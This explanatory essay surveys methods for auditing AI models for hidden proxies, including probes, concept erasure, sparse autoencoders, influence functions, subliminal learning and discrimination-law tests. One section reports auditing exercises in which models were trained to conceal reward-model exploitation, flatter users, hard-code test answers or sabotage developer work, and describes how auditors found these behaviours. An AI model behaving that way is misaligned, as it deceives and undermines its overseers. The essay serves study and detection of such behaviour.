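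*Tracing the Latent Threads* (Hu, Li and Gao, 2026) compared real clinical notes that stated the patient's race with notes that gave only indirect cues, such as the need for a Spanish interpreter. The researchers trained separate probes on the two kinds of note for each of three language models, then checked which words each probe's direction corresponded to. The directions for stated race corresponded to words like "Asian" and "African", while those for indirect cues corresponded mostly to countries and regions. The one for White patients corresponded to Russia, because Russian was the most common language among the White patients in those notes. A probe trained to detect race can therefore learn something much narrower that correlates with race in its training data.

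Hu and colleagues next looked for individual neurons, the units inside a layer, whose output pointed in the same direction as a probe. The neurons found for stated race only partly overlapped with those found for indirect cues. This is relevant to *Fairness Pruning* (2026), which locates neurons by comparing prompts with different stated attributes but doesn't test whether the same neurons react to indirect cues.

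To test whether the neurons affected the models' answers, Hu and colleagues asked the models to guess patients' race from notes with only indirect cues. Llama-3.1-8B classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. The researchers then reversed and amplified the output of selected neurons in cases the models had got wrong. Reversing the neurons for stated race eliminated the most common wrong answer in all three models. Reversing those for indirect cues left some of the errors, possibly because other parts of the network carried the same information.

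This test is fairly easy to pass. There were only three possible answers, so suppressing the wrong one left two. Qwen2.5-7B had also made only 36 errors, and Mistral-7B only 21. Activation strength can also be a poor guide to how much neurons affect the answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, the neurons for indirect cues about Asian patients were more active than those for stated race, yet reversing them had less effect on the answers.

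### When the attribute goes with the diagnosis

LEACE has a further problem if the attribute is associated with what the model is supposed to predict. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was whether the patient had a chest tube, which shows they have been treated. A chest tube isn't a protected attribute, but the same mathematics would apply to race or sex.

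Of the patients' X-rays that showed a tube, 88% also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. Suppose a linear score for collapsed lungs is 1 when the lung has collapsed and 0 when it hasn't. The average is then 0.88 for X-rays with a tube and 0.11 for those without. LEACE requires the two averages to be equal. One way to achieve this is to lower the score of every X-ray with a tube by 0.77:

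| | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, no tube | 1 | 1 |
| Collapsed lung, tube | 1 | 0.23 |
| No collapse, no tube | 0 | 0 |
| No collapse, tube | 0 | −0.77 |

The average no longer differs between X-rays with and without a tube. But among those with a collapsed lung, the score now perfectly separates X-rays with a tube from those without, which it didn't before. Treated collapsed lungs are also harder to tell from healthy ones. He and colleagues proved that this conflict is unavoidable when the attribute and the diagnosis are associated. In that case, activations can't hide the attribute from linear classifiers both overall and within each diagnosis without also losing all linear information about the diagnosis.

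In their experiment, an attacker could still detect chest tubes after erasure among X-rays with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, compared with 0.870 before. Yet a linear probe for the tubes had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE. On new X-rays with mixed diagnoses, an attacker using the better of a linear classifier and a small neural network reached 0.804. Because the diagnosis alone was enough to reach 0.886, an auditor might have concluded that the activations revealed nothing beyond the diagnosis. Erasure also lowered the AUC of a linear classifier for collapsed lungs from 0.907 to 0.731.

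He and colleagues also tried a version of LEACE that makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. With this version, the AUC for collapsed lungs fell only to 0.865, and the tube was about as hard to detect among X-rays with the same diagnosis (0.767). Neither version prevented a nonlinear attacker from detecting the tube.

The conflict probably helps explain the biography experiment, where gender was associated with profession and the gap between women and men returned after retraining. It would also affect a lender that erased race from its model's activations in a place where default rates differ by race. Any linear score that still predicted default would have to differ by race among some people with the same repayment outcome.

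### Shortcut or shared biology

If erasing age makes a model worse at detecting a disease, the model may have been using age as a shortcut, or the erasure may have removed genuine signs of the disease. The latter can happen when a disease resembles ageing. For example, glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, becomes much more common with age, and both glaucoma and ageing change the appearance of the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye.

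In *Shortcut or Overlap?*, Ritvij Sharma (2026) proposed a test to tell the two explanations apart. It relies on the fact that a shortcut stops being useful when age and sex no longer predict who has the disease, whereas a biological overlap remains. (This is not the Sharma at Upstart who designed the input screen.)

Sharma first trained a linear classifier to detect a disease from a model's activations, used ordinary erasure to remove the directions for sex and for being 60 or older, then retrained the classifier and measured the drop in AUC. Sharma then paired each patient who had the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age was within two years of theirs, and repeated the procedure on these pairs.

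Removing any two directions may cost some accuracy. To allow for this, Sharma shuffled the ages and sexes among the patients, calculated directions from the shuffled labels, and erased those instead. The result of interest is

excess change = change in AUC with the real labels − average change with shuffled labels.

Among matched patients, the excess should be close to zero if the model was using a shortcut and negative if there is an overlap. Sharma averaged the result over 20 random sets of pairs because a single set could be misleading.

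The study covered six foundation models, three for photographs of the back of the eye and three for chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model, disease and dataset. Among all patients, erasing age and sex reduced the AUC in every one. These are the results for glaucoma:

| Dataset and model | Change among all patients | Excess change, matched on age | Excess change, matched on age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
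| ODIR-5K, RETFound | −0.022 | −0.008 | −0.0003 |
| ODIR-5K, DINOv2 | −0.008 | +0.001 | −0.0009 |
| ODIR-5K, Dual-IFM | −0.021 | −0.003 | +0.0005 |
| PAPILA, RETFound | −0.057 | +0.017 | Not tested |
| PAPILA, DINOv2 | −0.090 | +0.003 | Not tested |
| PAPILA, Dual-IFM | −0.032 | +0.010 | Not tested |

The chest X-ray results were similar. For an enlarged heart, a small loss in performance remained after matching on age and disappeared after matching on sex as well. An auditor who matched only on age would have mistaken a shortcut based on sex for biology. In every combination matched on both traits, the excess loss was within 0.001 of zero. Ritvij Sharma concludes that shortcuts are the best explanation for all 12 results.

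That conclusion depends on how large an overlap the test can detect. Sharma estimates the test's resolution at 0.005 AUC, because artificial data with a shortcut but no overlap sometimes gave false results of up to that size. In another check, Sharma planted a real overlap by shifting the activations of patients with glaucoma along the age direction. With a shift of half a standard deviation, erasure reduced the AUC among all patients by 0.125, but the excess among matched patients was only −0.007. The retrained classifier had recovered most of the lost signal from other, correlated directions.

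A large overlap can thus produce an excess barely above the test's resolution, so the test could easily miss a modest overlap in the ODIR-5K photographs. The evidence is stronger for the enlarged heart, where the same planted shift produced an excess of −0.024 in the one model tested. The PAPILA results are the least certain because the dataset provided only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex, and one of the averages was off by 0.017 in a direction that neither explanation predicts.

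### How little a probe reveals about use

Ritvij Sharma also found that the models that encoded age most clearly were not the ones that relied on it most. In the PAPILA photographs, a probe could explain 65% of the variation in age from RETFound's activations but only 34% from DINOv2's, yet erasing age and sex reduced DINOv2's performance more. In the ODIR-5K photographs, DINOv2's performance fell the least among the three models. How much a classifier relied on age depended mainly on how strongly age was associated with the disease in its training data. PAPILA's healthy volunteers were younger than its patients, so age helped predict disease there.

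Further training can increase the reliance without visibly changing performance. When Sharma partly retrained RETFound on PAPILA, its AUC for glaucoma barely changed. But among people with healthy eyes, the correlation between age and glaucoma score rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50, so a healthy older person became more likely to get a high score. On the much larger ODIR-5K dataset, the AUC improved substantially and the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15.

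Erasure also did not remove age from the activations. After LEACE, linear probes did no better than chance, but a small neural network could still tell from RETFound's activations whether patients in ODIR-5K were 60 or older. Its AUC was 0.721, compared with 0.722 before erasure. A hospital that used a nonlinear classifier on the activations after erasure could therefore still get diagnoses that depend on age.

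Encoding might also matter for privacy, because if a model strongly encodes who a patient is, it might be easier to find out that the patient's X-rays were in its training data. Askari and Golnari (2026) tested this in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*. They trained 200 classifiers on the activations of chest X-ray models, using a random half of the patients for each classifier. They then compared how strongly the activations encoded patients' sex, race and age with how easily an attacker could tell from a classifier's scores whether a particular patient was in its training data.

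How strongly a patient's attributes were encoded was essentially unrelated to how exposed the patient was. In all 72 comparisons on X-rays from Stanford, the correlation was close enough to zero to rule out anything beyond ±0.1. The same was true of 22 of 28 comparisons on a second collection, from the US National Institutes of Health. The six exceptions all concerned age, and in each the correlation was negative: patients whose age was more strongly encoded were slightly less exposed. Training length mattered far more. With one model, the attacker's AUC rose from 0.694 to 0.907 when a classifier went through its training data 30 times instead of five, but diagnosis did not improve.

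Erasing the demographic directions with LEACE left the privacy risk unchanged but affected diagnoses. With a model called BiomedCLIP, small neural networks had misclassified sick patients as healthy at a rate 16.7 percentage points higher for those under 40 than for the largest age group. Erasure reduced this gap to 5.4 points. With another model, RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. For patients aged 80 and over, the error rate with BiomedCLIP rose from 2.7 points below the largest group's rate to 3.5 points above it.

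Removing information related to age changed which patients were classified as healthy, which is evidence that the classification used that information. A probe alone could not have shown this. Askari and Golnari did not repeat the erasure on matched patients, so they can't say how much of the removed information reflected age and how much reflected disease that looks like ageing. They also found that a small neural network could still identify patients' sex from RAD-DINO's activations after erasure, with an AUC of 0.994.

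## Searching for links nobody has named

Probes, erasure and input screens all start from an attribute the auditor has chosen, and the automated paired-input tests started from a list a language model wrote. An auditor with no such list needs a tool that finds candidate attributes in the data or in the model itself. Sparse autoencoders are the best-developed tool of this kind.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

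A single number in an activation usually responds to several unrelated things, so reading the numbers one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features. It can have many more features than the activation has numbers, but only a few can be active for any one input. The reason, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position*, is that a large collection of texts covers many concepts while a single sentence involves only a few.

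Each feature has a direction *d*, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation, and a strength *z*, which is never negative. The SAE reconstructs an activation *x* as

*x̂* = *b* + *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the directions, the constant and the rule for calculating the strengths to minimize

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the feature strengths, scaled by *λ*. Suppose the activation is (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use the first feature at strength 3 and the second at strength 4, for a penalty of 7*λ*, or the third alone at strength 5, for a penalty of 5*λ*. Both options reconstruct the activation perfectly, so training favours the single feature because its penalty is smaller. Many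 recent SAEs drop the penalty and instead set all but the few largest strengths to zero.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, so its features come without names. To name a feature, they collect texts in which it is strong and texts in which it is absent, and have a language model describe what distinguishes the first set. They can check the description by having a language model label new texts for whether they contain the concept, then measuring how well the labels match the feature. Early work on a small language model produced descriptions such as "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

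### From features to hypotheses

If a feature predicts some outcome, its description is a hypothesis about what drives that outcome. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called HypotheSAEs. They tried it on news headlines and clicks, restaurant reviews and star ratings, and US congressional speeches and the speaker's party.

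A ready-made network turns each text into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers representing the whole text, and the researchers train an SAE on these embeddings. The lasso then selects the features that best predict the outcome, and a language model describes each one. To test the descriptions, a language model reads texts not used in the earlier steps and marks whether each contains the described concept. The researchers then check whether these marks predict the outcome. The SAE has no role in this test, so a description that misrepresents its feature will probably fail.

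HypotheSAEs produced 20 hypotheses for each of three datasets, and 45 of the 60 were statistically significant when tested alongside the others. The best of three rival methods produced 24 significant hypotheses. HypotheSAEs cost $1.29 and took 18 minutes on the speeches, compared with about $70 and 15 hours for the most expensive rival.

Some of the hypotheses were new even though researchers had already studied the same data closely. Economists had listed 300 phrases that mark a speech as Republican or Democratic, and counts of those phrases predicted the speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 hypotheses from HypotheSAEs raised the AUC to 0.74. The hypotheses were also easier to interpret. The economists' list included "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase but didn't indicate whether Democrats praised or attacked them. The matching hypothesis was that the speaker criticizes oil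 companies.

The same procedure can compare models. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) lists features that distinguish one model's answers from another's. For example, it found that Grok-4 asked users for more context much more often than GPT-5 did.

To look for hidden proxies, an auditor would use the model's own decisions as the outcome. Peng and colleagues suggest doing this for hiring tools, where most research has tested only demographic features chosen in advance. For loan applications, this would produce a list of features that tend to accompany refusal. Many would be harmless, such as mentions of missed payments. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes a version that controls for known factors when selecting features, which would help remove features that merely repeat an applicant's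 income. The auditor would still have to check whether each remaining feature reveals a protected attribute, then change that feature in a paired-input test to see whether the decision changes. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also combines generating many hypotheses with formally testing them.

### What raters reward

Developers often train language models on preference data, in which people see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A model can learn any pattern in those choices, including ones the developers never noticed. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva, Milli and colleagues searched seven preference datasets for such patterns. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two answers' embeddings, with 32 features per dataset and about four active for each pair. They then estimated how much each feature changed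 an answer's chance of being chosen, after controlling for length.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes practical steps | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
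| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance | +10 |

A prepared list could easily miss the result for sustainability. Raters may dislike environmentalism itself, or they may only have disliked answers that raised it when nobody had asked. Movva and colleagues point out that a model can learn a feature even if it doesn't cause people's choices. LMArena users often voted for harmful answers over refusals, and correcting the labels from those votes improved safety by 37% on a benchmark without reducing general performance.

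The researchers also had 5,000 pairs for which raters had explained their choices. In 60% of them, the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features picked at random. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people give, although about a third of the explanations would have matched by chance.

### Why SAEs do worse on known concepts

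If the auditor already knows what to look for, simpler tools work better. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared classifiers on 113 tasks, such as telling whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations, even when examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. The same year, Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detected 500 concepts, and four simpler methods beat the SAE. One of them was to ask a language model whether the concept was present. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced it would give SAEs lower priority.

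Peng and colleagues argue that the results are compatible with the successes of HypotheSAEs. An SAE's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses its features starts at a disadvantage. But an SAE produces a list of concepts that nobody had to specify, while a probe finds only the concept it was trained for, such as basketball players. The SAE's errors also matter less in discovery, because researchers can test each concept directly once they have named it.

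Peng and Movva developed HypotheSAEs, so they have a stake in it, though they acknowledge that the division between known and unknown concepts may be too neat. Later tests can catch a false lead, but they can't recover a concept the SAE lost, because that concept never appears on the list of candidates. An auditor should therefore use an SAE to get suggestions and an ordinary probe to follow them up.

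### What the list leaves out

The preference study gives a rough idea of how much information can be lost. Its SAE features predicted people's choices with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a language model trained directly on the choices. The features achieved 67% of the language model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement a classifier could get from the embeddings. The embeddings must therefore have captured only about 80% of the language model's improvement. Most of the loss happened before the SAE was applied, so a better SAE would not have recovered most of the missing information.

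Descriptions can also be wrong. Movva and colleagues proved a limit on how much this matters for HypotheSAEs. Let the separation of a feature be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without it, where outcomes run from 0 to 1. Then

separation of the description ≥ separation of the feature − *δ*,

where

*δ* = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (share of texts without the feature or without the concept, whichever is smaller).

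Precision here is how often the feature is active when the described concept is present, and recall is how often the concept is present when the feature is active. For example, a feature might be active in 10% of loan applications, and a model might approve 40% of those and 60% of the rest, a separation of 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.95, *δ* is about 0.06, so the description must have a separation of at least 0.14. If both are 0.80, *δ* is 0.22, which exceeds the feature's separation, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The description might still predict approvals, but it might equally have missed the part of the feature that predicts them.

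A description can pass a statistical test even if it fits its feature only loosely. In the preference study, the researchers kept a description if its labels correlated significantly with the feature across 300 pairs. With 32 features to test, a correlation of about 0.18 would be enough to pass. The researchers call the descriptions a starting point and advise users to read examples across the full range of a feature's strength.

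The same check discards features that nobody can describe. That is sensible for someone who wants readable hypotheses, but an auditor looking for hidden proxies may need those features. An SAE trained on a chest X-ray model might well contain a feature that tracks race. Researchers who looked at the X-rays that activate it most strongly would face the same problem as the radiologists who studied the heat maps.

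There is also no single correct list of features to find. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features (cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026). The lasso was similarly unstable in the simulated mortgage data. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

### Searching for something planted

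There is no complete list of the proxies a model learns naturally, so researchers can't easily tell how many a search has missed. They can get around this by planting a behaviour in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it.

Samuel Marks and colleagues organized the best-known exercise of this kind in 2025. The model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*). Four teams searched for this hidden objective and three found it. The successful teams could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

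That is too few teams to show which kind of access made the difference. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor, so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and trained them not to reveal the behaviour. The auditor could always chat with the model under audit, and usually had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end and succeeded if any of them was right.

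| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, with many varied openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with many varied openings | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer, with many varied openings | 51.6% |
| Reading conversations from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

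The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though they helped with a model that had learned to express scepticism about AI regulation. The auditor succeeded in 8 of 16 runs with an SAE and 1 of 16 without, but it succeeded in 14 or 15 with other tools.

Sometimes the SAE found the right evidence and the auditor failed to use it. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The auditor was Haiku 4.5, which was far from the strongest model available by late 2026, and a more capable one might have made the connection.

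The way the researchers planted the behaviour affected the success rate as much as the choice of tool did. The average success rate across tools was 51% when they trained a model on documents describing the behaviour and used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. It fell to 22% when they trained the model on example conversations and used the stronger method.

A human can still add to an automated search. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit on five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher given two hours to study the results classified all five models correctly. The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although its notes on individual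 conversations almost always flagged the sabotage. The auditor lost this evidence when it summarized thousands of conversations, much as an average correlation can hide a rare but revealing value.

These exercises probably make the search look easier than it would be for a natural proxy. In the 2025 exercise and in AuditBench, auditors were looking for something a person had described in a sentence before planting it. Extra training on a narrow topic also tends to leave a compact trace in the model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours which emerge more diffusely may be harder to find. A proxy made of hundreds of weak cues could be spread throughout a network from the start of training. It would also be hard to tell whether an auditor had found it, because success in these exercises means matching the planted description, and a natural proxy has none.

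### Tracing a behaviour to its training data

Another approach is to find which training examples led a model to behave as it does. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see what changes, but repeating this for millions of examples would take far too much computation. Influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

Let *f* be some measure of the model's behaviour, such as the probability it gives to a particular answer. The influence on *f* of giving a training example slightly more weight is

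influence = −*g*(*f*) · *H*⁻¹ · *g*(example).

Here *g*(*f*) lists, for each of the model's weights, how much *f* would change if that weight rose slightly, and *g*(example) does the same for the model's error on the training example. *H* describes how sharply the total error curves as the weights move away from their trained values. If it curves sharply, moving the weights far would greatly raise the error on the other examples, so one more example can change the weights only a little.

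For example, suppose a model has a single weight and predicts the same number of insurance claims for everyone. Its four training examples are 0, 0, 0 and 4, so the average squared error is lowest at a prediction of 1. At that point, *g* for the example of 4 is 2 × (1 − 4) = −6, *H* is 2, and *g*(*f*) is 1 if *f* is the prediction itself. The influence is therefore 3. Each example has a quarter of the total weight, so removing this one should lower the prediction by about 0.75, to 0.25. Retraining without it would actually give 0. The estimate is rough because the example is a quarter of the data, and it improves as each example becomes a smaller share of the total.

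For a large network, *H* has too many entries to calculate, so researchers approximate it. Roger Grosse and colleagues did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). The most influential training texts for the smallest models tended to share words with the prompt and answer, even when they were otherwise irrelevant, while those for the largest models were more often related in theme. In larger models, training texts in one language also had more influence on answers in another.

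This is some of the most direct evidence that larger models make less literal connections. An auditor who searched the training data for key words would miss more of what shaped a large model than a small one. People could still recognize the connections when they read the texts, so the connections were not hidden in the strongest sense. The method also had limitations, and influence dropped to almost nothing when the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases in a training text. Influence functions can identify the examples that mattered, but someone still has to work out what those examples have in common.

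### A preference hidden in numbers

In subliminal learning, the influential training examples appear unrelated to the behaviour. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They then ask it to continue lists of random numbers and discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers. A second copy of the original model, the student, trains on the remaining replies without seeing the instruction about cats. After training, the student is more likely to name the cat when asked for its favourite animal.

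Reading the numbers would not reveal the teacher's preference, but researchers have proposed several ways the student could learn it from them. A model may store "owl" and "087" in overlapping ways, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. The student may also learn the preference mostly from the few points where a cat-loving teacher would choose a different number from a teacher with some other preference. A third explanation is that the instruction that gives the teacher its preference acts like a fixed shift in the teacher's activations, and the student learns a similar shift because that helps it reproduce the numbers.

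The link between the numbers and cats exists only inside the models, unlike the link between postcode and race. It is strongest when teacher and student start as the same model, and usually weak or absent otherwise, because the numbers can act as a proxy for cats only in a network that already connects the two.

Nief and colleagues argued in June 2026 that the effect is an artifact of LoRA, a cheap method of further training. Full fine-tuning can adjust every weight. LoRA leaves the original table of weights *W*₀ alone and adds a correction built from two much thinner tables:

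*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*.

The rank *r* limits how complicated the correction can be, and *α* scales the correction. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 has 16 million weights, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 64,000 numbers. Nief and colleagues trained students on 10,000 examples at a range of ranks. The preference was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning.

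Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended on using the same instruction in training and testing. In one test, students trained under Qwen's default instruction, which gives the model's name and maker, chose the wolf 50% of the time with that instruction. Without it, they chose the wolf 13% of the time, compared with 9% for the untrained model. They concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a reliable channel.

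Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) replied in November with *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They pointed out that Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) for every rank, although low ranks need larger adjustments. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks acquired the preference most strongly, and the effect declined steadily as rank increased. With about 26,000 examples, a student of rank 1 named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student.

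Full fine-tuning also gave the student a strong preference for cats when it trained on 500,000 different examples. Going over 10,000 examples 40 times did not have the same effect at high ranks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a student can memorize a small number of examples, but that memorizing gets harder with every new one, until a general shift towards cats becomes the simplest way to fit them all. Consistent with this, penalties that keep a model's weights close to their starting values made the transfer stronger, though one might expect them to block it.

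The effect also appears under full fine-tuning, so it can't be an artifact of LoRA, but it may still be fragile. Feng and colleagues tested student models with the same default instruction used in training, and reported results at whichever learning rate gave the strongest preference. Their results show that the effect can happen, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use. Because the same data can have almost no effect in one training run and a large effect in another, someone who checks a set of AI-generated training data can't declare it safe without knowing how developers will train on it.

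The effect can also cross from text to images. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students that could handle both text and pictures on 100,000 number sequences. In 53 of 56 students, the activations for unrelated pictures moved towards those for pictures of the teacher's favourite thing. For animals and colours, they moved on average about 5% of the distance between the activations for pictures of that thing and those for pictures of similar things. When the researchers used a student whose teacher favoured cats to interpret prompts for an image generator, "My favorite cute creature" produced a cat 8.9 percentage points more often. Students whose teachers favoured a colour or art style had almost no such effect on the generated images.

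The student models mostly picked up the topic from their teachers. Students of a teacher that hated cats also produced more pictures of cats, and two of the three almost never named the cat as an animal they hated.

The same study contains the most encouraging result for an auditor. Amjith and colleagues compared each student's weights with the original model's and calculated which words the changes made more likely. This identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the generated images. So a signal's effect on the model may be easy to identify even when nobody can find the signal in the training data. However, the method needs the original model for comparison, and it worked on students that had each learned one narrow trait. No such comparison is available for a model that acquired thousands of links during its main training.

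### Whether people can learn a machine's concept

A concept without a name might still be teachable by example. Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess only by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that separated the line of play it chose from worse alternatives. These concepts can involve a whole sequence of moves, which makes them hard to see in any single position.

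They then kept only the candidate concepts that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and that a weaker version of the network could learn from examples. The second requirement matters because a direction that doesn't improve any other player's moves may be a quirk of one network.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's choices for those positions, and finally tried to solve new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. The experiment had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice with unusual puzzles. It measured whether players found the moves, which they could learn to do without being able to explain the idea behind them.

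The ophthalmologists who learned to tell male from female eyes are a closer parallel for hidden proxies than the grandmasters, but they learned from signs that researchers had already put into words. To detect race in chest X-rays, radiologists would have to learn from examples alone, as the grandmasters did. Researchers could show the radiologists the X-rays that are most distinctive to a network, tell them each patient's race, and then test them on new X-rays. This might not work, because the networks may depend on differences in brightness too slight for the human eye, which teaching could not make visible. The grandmasters could already see every piece on the board and only had to learn AlphaZero's new ways of using the pieces. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) uses SAEs to look for concepts in chess networks without labelled examples,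 which could supply more candidates for teaching.

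## What discrimination law asks an auditor to show

An auditor who can't name a proxy may still be able to show that a model's decisions are unlawful, depending on whether the law restricts the effects of a decision or the grounds for it.

In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a practice that seems neutral but disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. European law makes a similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

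Borrowers who bring a disparate-impact claim against a lender have to show that its model produces unequal outcomes, but not how. The lender can reply that the model serves a business need, and the borrowers can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative. Prince and Schwarcz think the business-need defense makes disparate-impact law ineffective against proxies, because a proxy improves the model's predictions and the lender can cite that improvement. The Upstart audit suggests that borrowers have a better chance than they think, because Relman Colfax identified an alternative model with smaller disparities even though it had found no close proxies.

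Disparate treatment is harder to show because American courts usually look for intent. Hellman (2025), in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, discusses a Massachusetts law that favoured veterans for state jobs when almost 98% of veterans were men. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the law was sex discrimination only if legislators had adopted the preference because it would harm women, not merely despite that harm. Nobody intends a hidden proxy, so under this test one would almost never count as disparate treatment.

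### A hiring tool that passed overall

The usual American measure of disparate impact in hiring is the four-fifths rule. An auditor divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. A ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny if the gap is also too large to be chance, which the auditor checks by calculating

*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The difference is statistically significant if *z* is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If an employer selects 40 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 White ones, the ratio is 0.67 and *z* is −2.8. With the same rates but only 30 applicants in each group, *z* is −1.5, so the difference is not statistically significant and the employer passes this test.

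*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone the model didn't recommend.

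Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants and 58.3% of White applicants. The lowest ratio was 0.90, well above the threshold. But when the researchers tested positions separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of them and against Asian applicants in 5.3%. Of all applications from Black applicants, 26% went to positions with adverse impact against their group, as did 15% of those from Asian applicants. These figures include a correction for testing hundreds of positions. Without it, the researchers found adverse impact against Black applicants in 17.6% of positions.

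*AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, uses warehouse and finance jobs to explain the discrepancy. Suppose a model recommends 70% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 40% and 60% for finance jobs. If each group applies equally often to both kinds of job, the overall rates are 55% and 60%, a ratio of 0.92. The ratio for finance jobs alone is 0.67.

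The study found these disparities without finding a proxy. The games didn't openly reveal anyone's race, and pymetrics tried to remove disparities from each model before using it. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the models had inferred race from the way people played. They also did not test whether the games predicted success at work, which an employer defending the tool would need evidence of. The researchers lacked usable data on race for about 62% of applicants. They expect this made them miss some adverse impact, though applicants who report their race may differ from those who don't.

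The models tended to reject the same people. Among those who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Rejections were close to independent in an earlier experiment that sent invented applications to 108 large American companies. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that reliance on a single vendor explains the difference, but the earlier experiment also deliberately made its applications about equally appealing, which gave companies little reason to reject the same ones. Sharing a vendor could still spread a proxy from one employer to another, since 42 of the pymetrics models served more than one company.

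### Showing the grounds for a decision

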